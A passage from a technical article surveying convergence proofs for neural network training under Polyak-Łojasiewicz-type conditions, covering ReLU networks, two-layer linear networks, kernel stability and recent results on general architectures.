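where the sum for example i includes only the neurons active on xᵢ.

Second, an example does not lose all its active neurons. Suppose yᵢ is positive and some neuron with a positive output weight is active on xᵢ at the start. If the prediction for xᵢ is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must still be active. If the prediction is zero or negative, the error on this example pushes active neurons with positive output weights to respond more strongly to xᵢ. The other examples may push in the opposite direction, but their combined effect is at most about ‖G‖·√n·max|yᵢ|, which the condition on G keeps below the push from example i. The same argument holds for negative yᵢ, with the signs reversed.

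The output weights must not change sign during training. Gradient flow conserves aₖ² − ‖wₖ‖² for every neuron, so an output weight that starts larger in absolute value than ‖wₖ‖ never reaches zero and so keeps its sign. Standard software does not initialise networks this way, and Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without this condition.

Third, a random neuron is active on a given example with probability ½, and its output weight independently has the right sign with probability ½. All m neurons fail for a given example with probability (¾)ᵐ, so some example has no suitable neuron with probability at most n(¾)ᵐ. This bound is small once m is a large enough multiple of log n, which explains the logarithm in the required width.

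For any initial scale of the output weights, μ(t) ends up at least of order 1/n. Since |aₖ| stays at least ‖wₖ‖, the absolute value of the prediction for xᵢ is at most ‖xᵢ‖ times the average of aₖ² in the lower bound on μ(t). A network that has fitted yᵢ must therefore have an average of at least |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖, so the bound improves as the fit does. A well-conditioned kernel also gives a PL constant of order 1/n for the averaged loss.

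### The price of nearly perpendicular inputs

This result does not need lazy training, because the theorem allows small initial weights and the neurons can turn as far as needed to fit the data. With small initial weights and strongly correlated inputs, all neurons may turn towards the same direction early in training and then be unable to fit the examples separately. Nearly perpendicular inputs prevent this.

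However, random inputs meet the condition only if d is at least of order n². For 1,000 examples, that means a million input dimensions, up to a constant factor. A network with 37 neurons then has about 37 million input weights, so it is narrow but still heavily over-parameterised. As with Chatterjee's theorem, a linear model could fit the same data.

Training seems to succeed with far more examples than the theorem covers. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on 2,500 to 3,500 random inputs in 100 dimensions, with width proportional to log n. Training almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with 3,100 or more. In this dimension, the theorem covers only about √d = 10 examples, up to a constant factor. In further tests, the threshold grew in proportion to d, which suggests that a theorem for n of order d should be possible. Above the threshold, training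 can fail even though the network could fit the data exactly.

### The rate for perpendicular inputs

With exactly perpendicular inputs, the examples interact only through shared neurons, and the final rate depends on how many examples share one. Suppose the inputs have length 1, the targets are about 1 in size, and each neuron fits its own group of k examples. For each example in its group, a neuron needs wₖ·xᵢ to be about m/aₖ, so ‖wₖ‖² is about k·m²/aₖ². Training makes the two layers nearly equal in size, which gives aₖ²/m ≈ √k. The PL constant is then of order

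√k/n.

For 10,000 examples, μ is of order 0.0001 if every example has its own neuron and 0.01 if a single neuron fits them all. Sharing a neuron speeds up training because the shared neuron has to grow larger, which amplifies the gradient. Dana and colleagues prove that every order between 1/n and 1/√n can occur, using initializations that divide the examples into groups that each share a neuron.

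They conjecture that ordinary random starts lead to the fast end of this range, 1/√n. In 500 runs with 2,000 input dimensions and between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, the measured rate fell roughly as 1/√n. This supports the conjecture, but the number of examples varied only by a factor of two, which is a short range for estimating an exponent.

At the start μ is only of order 1/n, so training has to speed up later. A constant PL bound would apply the slow initial rate to the whole run. With one shared neuron, the loss hardly changes while the neuron grows exponentially, then drops sharply after a time of order √n·log n. The drop lasts only about 1/log n of this waiting time, so it looks abrupt only when n is extremely large. With several groups, the loss falls in steps, first for the groups with larger targets.

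### Linear networks and conserved quantities

A two-layer linear network, whose activation is the identity, can only represent linear functions, but its loss is non-convex in the weights, and both layers can change a great deal during training. If W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of input and output weights, with one column per neuron, the network's output for a given input depends on the weights only through the product W₁W₂ᵀ.

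Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, compare the network with the ordinary linear model that trains the product directly. They assume that the loss of the linear model is strongly convex with constant μ and smooth, and that its minimum is zero. For the network, neither PL nor smoothness holds with a single constant over the whole space. At each step, however, the network's loss satisfies the PL inequality with

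μₜ = μ · (λ_min(W₁W₁ᵀ) + λ_min(W₂W₂ᵀ)),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The smoothness constant along the step also depends on the current weights and the loss.

Xu and colleagues point out that a positive μₜ at every step is not enough for a geometric rate. If μₜ divided by the smoothness constant tends to zero, each step may remove an ever smaller fraction of the loss. The proof therefore needs a lower bound for the whole run, which comes from the imbalance

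W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂ᵀW₂.

Gradient flow conserves this matrix, and gradient descent with small steps changes it only slightly. If the initial imbalance is large enough, or the initial product is close enough to the solution, the two smallest eigenvalues cannot both approach zero.

The one-point example is a network of this kind. Gradient flow keeps Σaᵣ² − Σwᵣ² equal to m, so the kernel ‖θ‖²/m is at least 1 and PL* holds with μ = 1 along the entire path, at any width. The flow cannot reach the points that made the ball condition fail, because Σaᵣ² − Σwᵣ² does not equal m there.

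If the weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the lower bound is positive with probability 1 when the width is at least the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. The theorem also allows the step size to grow during training, because the landscape becomes smoother as the loss falls. Near a minimum, the number of steps is proportional to the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on the sum of eigenvalues. In earlier results it was proportional to the square of that ratio, so a ratio of 10 now requires about a tenth as many steps.

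Strong convexity is restrictive because, with the square loss, it requires at least as many examples as input dimensions, the opposite of Chatterjee's case. The network is over-parameterised only in the sense that many pairs of matrices have the same product.

### Global exponential convergence

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, October 2026) replaces strong convexity with the PL inequality, which also allows fewer examples than input dimensions. It uses the mean-field factor 1/m and speeds up the flow by a factor of m.

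Each neuron's input and output weights form one vector. Averaging the outer products of these vectors over all neurons gives a covariance matrix Σ whose size does not depend on the width. Let J be the diagonal matrix with entry 1 for each input and −1 for each output. Two numbers, g₁ and g₂, measure how well conditioned the starting point is. g₁ is the largest g for which Σ − gJ has no negative eigenvalue, and g₂ is the largest g for which Σ + gJ has none.

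Gradient flow changes Σ into ΦΣΦᵀ, where Φ is an invertible matrix with ΦJΦᵀ = J. It therefore changes Σ − gJ into Φ(Σ − gJ)Φᵀ, which cannot create negative eigenvalues, so g₁ and g₂ stay constant during training. The average outer product of the input weights then always has eigenvalues of at least g₁, as the input block of Σ − g₁J shows. The corresponding bound for the output weights is g₂.

If the linear model's loss satisfies PL with constant κ, the network's excess loss at time t is at most

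e^(−2κ(g₁+g₂)t)

times its initial value. If Σ starts as σ² times the identity, g₁ and g₂ both equal σ² and the exponent is −4σ²κt. No dimension appears in this rate, and the initial loss can be arbitrarily large. At finite width, random weights keep almost the same rate if the number of neurons is a sufficiently large multiple of the rank of Σ, plus a term for the permitted failure probability. Zhang and Peyré also prove geometric convergence for gradient descent within an explicit range of step sizes.

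The theorem is global in that it holds from every start with g₁ + g₂ > 0, but some starts do not meet this condition. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and all neurons connect only the first input to the first output. If the target depends only on the second input and output, then g₁ and g₂ are both zero, the gradient is zero, and training never starts.

Compared with Xu and colleagues' result, the new theorem gives the rate directly from the initial covariance and covers losses with many minimisers. Both proofs use conservation laws that require linearity. A ReLU neuron conserves only the difference between its two squared weights, so Dana and colleagues also need nearly perpendicular inputs to keep the examples apart.

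### Kernel stability and an assumed path

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, derive a local PL inequality for non-linear networks of any depth. They take a region of radius R around θ0, assume that the smallest kernel eigenvalue at the start is λ0 > 0, and assume that the kernel changes by at most C times the distance moved. The loss then satisfies PL in the region with

μ = λ0 − CR,

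provided this is positive. Here the kernel is divided by n, to match the averaged loss. This is the kernel-stability argument from the width proofs, with the stability taken as an assumption.

The title mentions a geometric rate, but the theorem in the May 2026 version assumes that the iterates never leave the region. Proving this is the hardest part of the ball theorems. An earlier result by the same researchers guarantees it only for a step size that decreases over time, and the new theorem uses a fixed one. The proof actually establishes PL*, so the loss must go to zero if the iterates stay in the region. Assuming that they stay therefore amounts to assuming that the region reaches an exact fit. A radius larger than the path-length bound would have guaranteed both conditions, but the theorem does not require the radius to be that large.

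Aich and colleagues also measured the quantities in their theorem. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons for 250 steps of size 0.001 to tell apart 11,982 handwritten threes and eights. On a sample of 100 images, the smallest kernel eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to about 0.062 in the first 15 steps and then stayed almost constant. From step 20 to step 200, the difference between the loss and its final value shrank by about 1.5% per step.

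The theorem does not explain this speed. With μ = 0.062, it guarantees only a 1.5% fall in the loss over the whole run. The kernel is divided by the number of examples, and adding the remaining images cannot raise its smallest eigenvalue before that division, so for the full training set μ is at most about 0.0005 and the guaranteed fall is at most about 0.01%. The loss probably fell faster because most of the error lay in directions with much larger eigenvalues, as in the reply to Bach's objection.

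The experiments show that the weights can leave the stable region. With 1,024 neurons per layer, they moved 1.87, compared with 0.17 for 512 neurons at the same step size, and the kernel became much worse conditioned. Halving the step size reduced the distance to 0.16 and restored the stable behaviour. Whether the weights stay close to the start therefore depends on the step size, and a proof has to establish that they do.

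### A different PL constant at every step

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers a much larger class of models, including transformers, the networks behind current language models. The June 2026 paper requires activations that are real-analytic, such as tanh, and one layer with more than n·d neurons, where d is the number of entries in each output. At each step s of gradient descent, the averaged square loss satisfies

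½‖∇L(θₛ)‖² ≥ (λₛ/n) · L(θₛ),

where λₛ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at θₛ, and λₛ is positive for almost every start.

The proof uses the fact that the determinant of the kernel is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Gradient descent visits countably many points, so for almost every starting point it misses this set at every step. The proof has to exclude finitely many step sizes, for which an update could map a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero. It also permits an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers.

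This argument shows that λₛ is positive but gives no lower bound that holds for all steps. The points can converge to a limit where the kernel is singular. Each step multiplies the loss by a factor below 1, but the product of infinitely many such factors need not be zero. If the factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the loss would never fall below half its initial value. Wang notes that λₛ may decay during training and cites Xu and Du's result on slow convergence with extra neurons as an example.

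The main theorem therefore guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a region near a stationary point, with gradient norm at most some tolerance τ, and not that the loss reaches zero. The PL-type inequality then bounds the loss by nτ²/(2λₛ), which can be large if λₛ is small. Lowering τ may also require smaller steps, because the proof's general bound on the region containing the path grows like 1/τ. Wang shows separately that every stationary point with a non-singular kernel is a global minimum, but the theorem does not establish that gradient descent ends near such a point.

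Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, call the width requirement "highly unrealistic". They prove convergence to stationarity for feedforward networks of any width, from any start and on any data, by adjusting the step size to the current weights and loss. For a network with q layers of weights, the smallest squared gradient norm in the first T steps is at most of order T^(−1/q). With two layers, reducing this bound a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. Their proof doesn't use a PL inequality, but concluding that a small gradient means a small loss requires one whose constant stays bounded away from zero along the training path.

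### A condition that allows saddles

Islamov and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, propose replacing PL with what they call the α-β condition. They argue that verifying PL for deep networks requires an impractical number of weights. The α-β condition allows saddle points, which PL excludes, and they prove convergence guarantees for gradient-based methods under it. Gradient descent started exactly at a saddle point never moves, so the condition cannot guarantee reaching a global minimum from every starting point.

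They give two-layer ReLU networks as one example that satisfies the condition. They also found that it held along the training paths of large models, including recurrent networks and transformers for language modelling. These measurements used many random seeds but cover only the points that training visited, so they cannot establish the condition for the rest of the landscape. The theoretical examples do not give precise values of the two constants, and how the constants change with the number of weights is still an open question.
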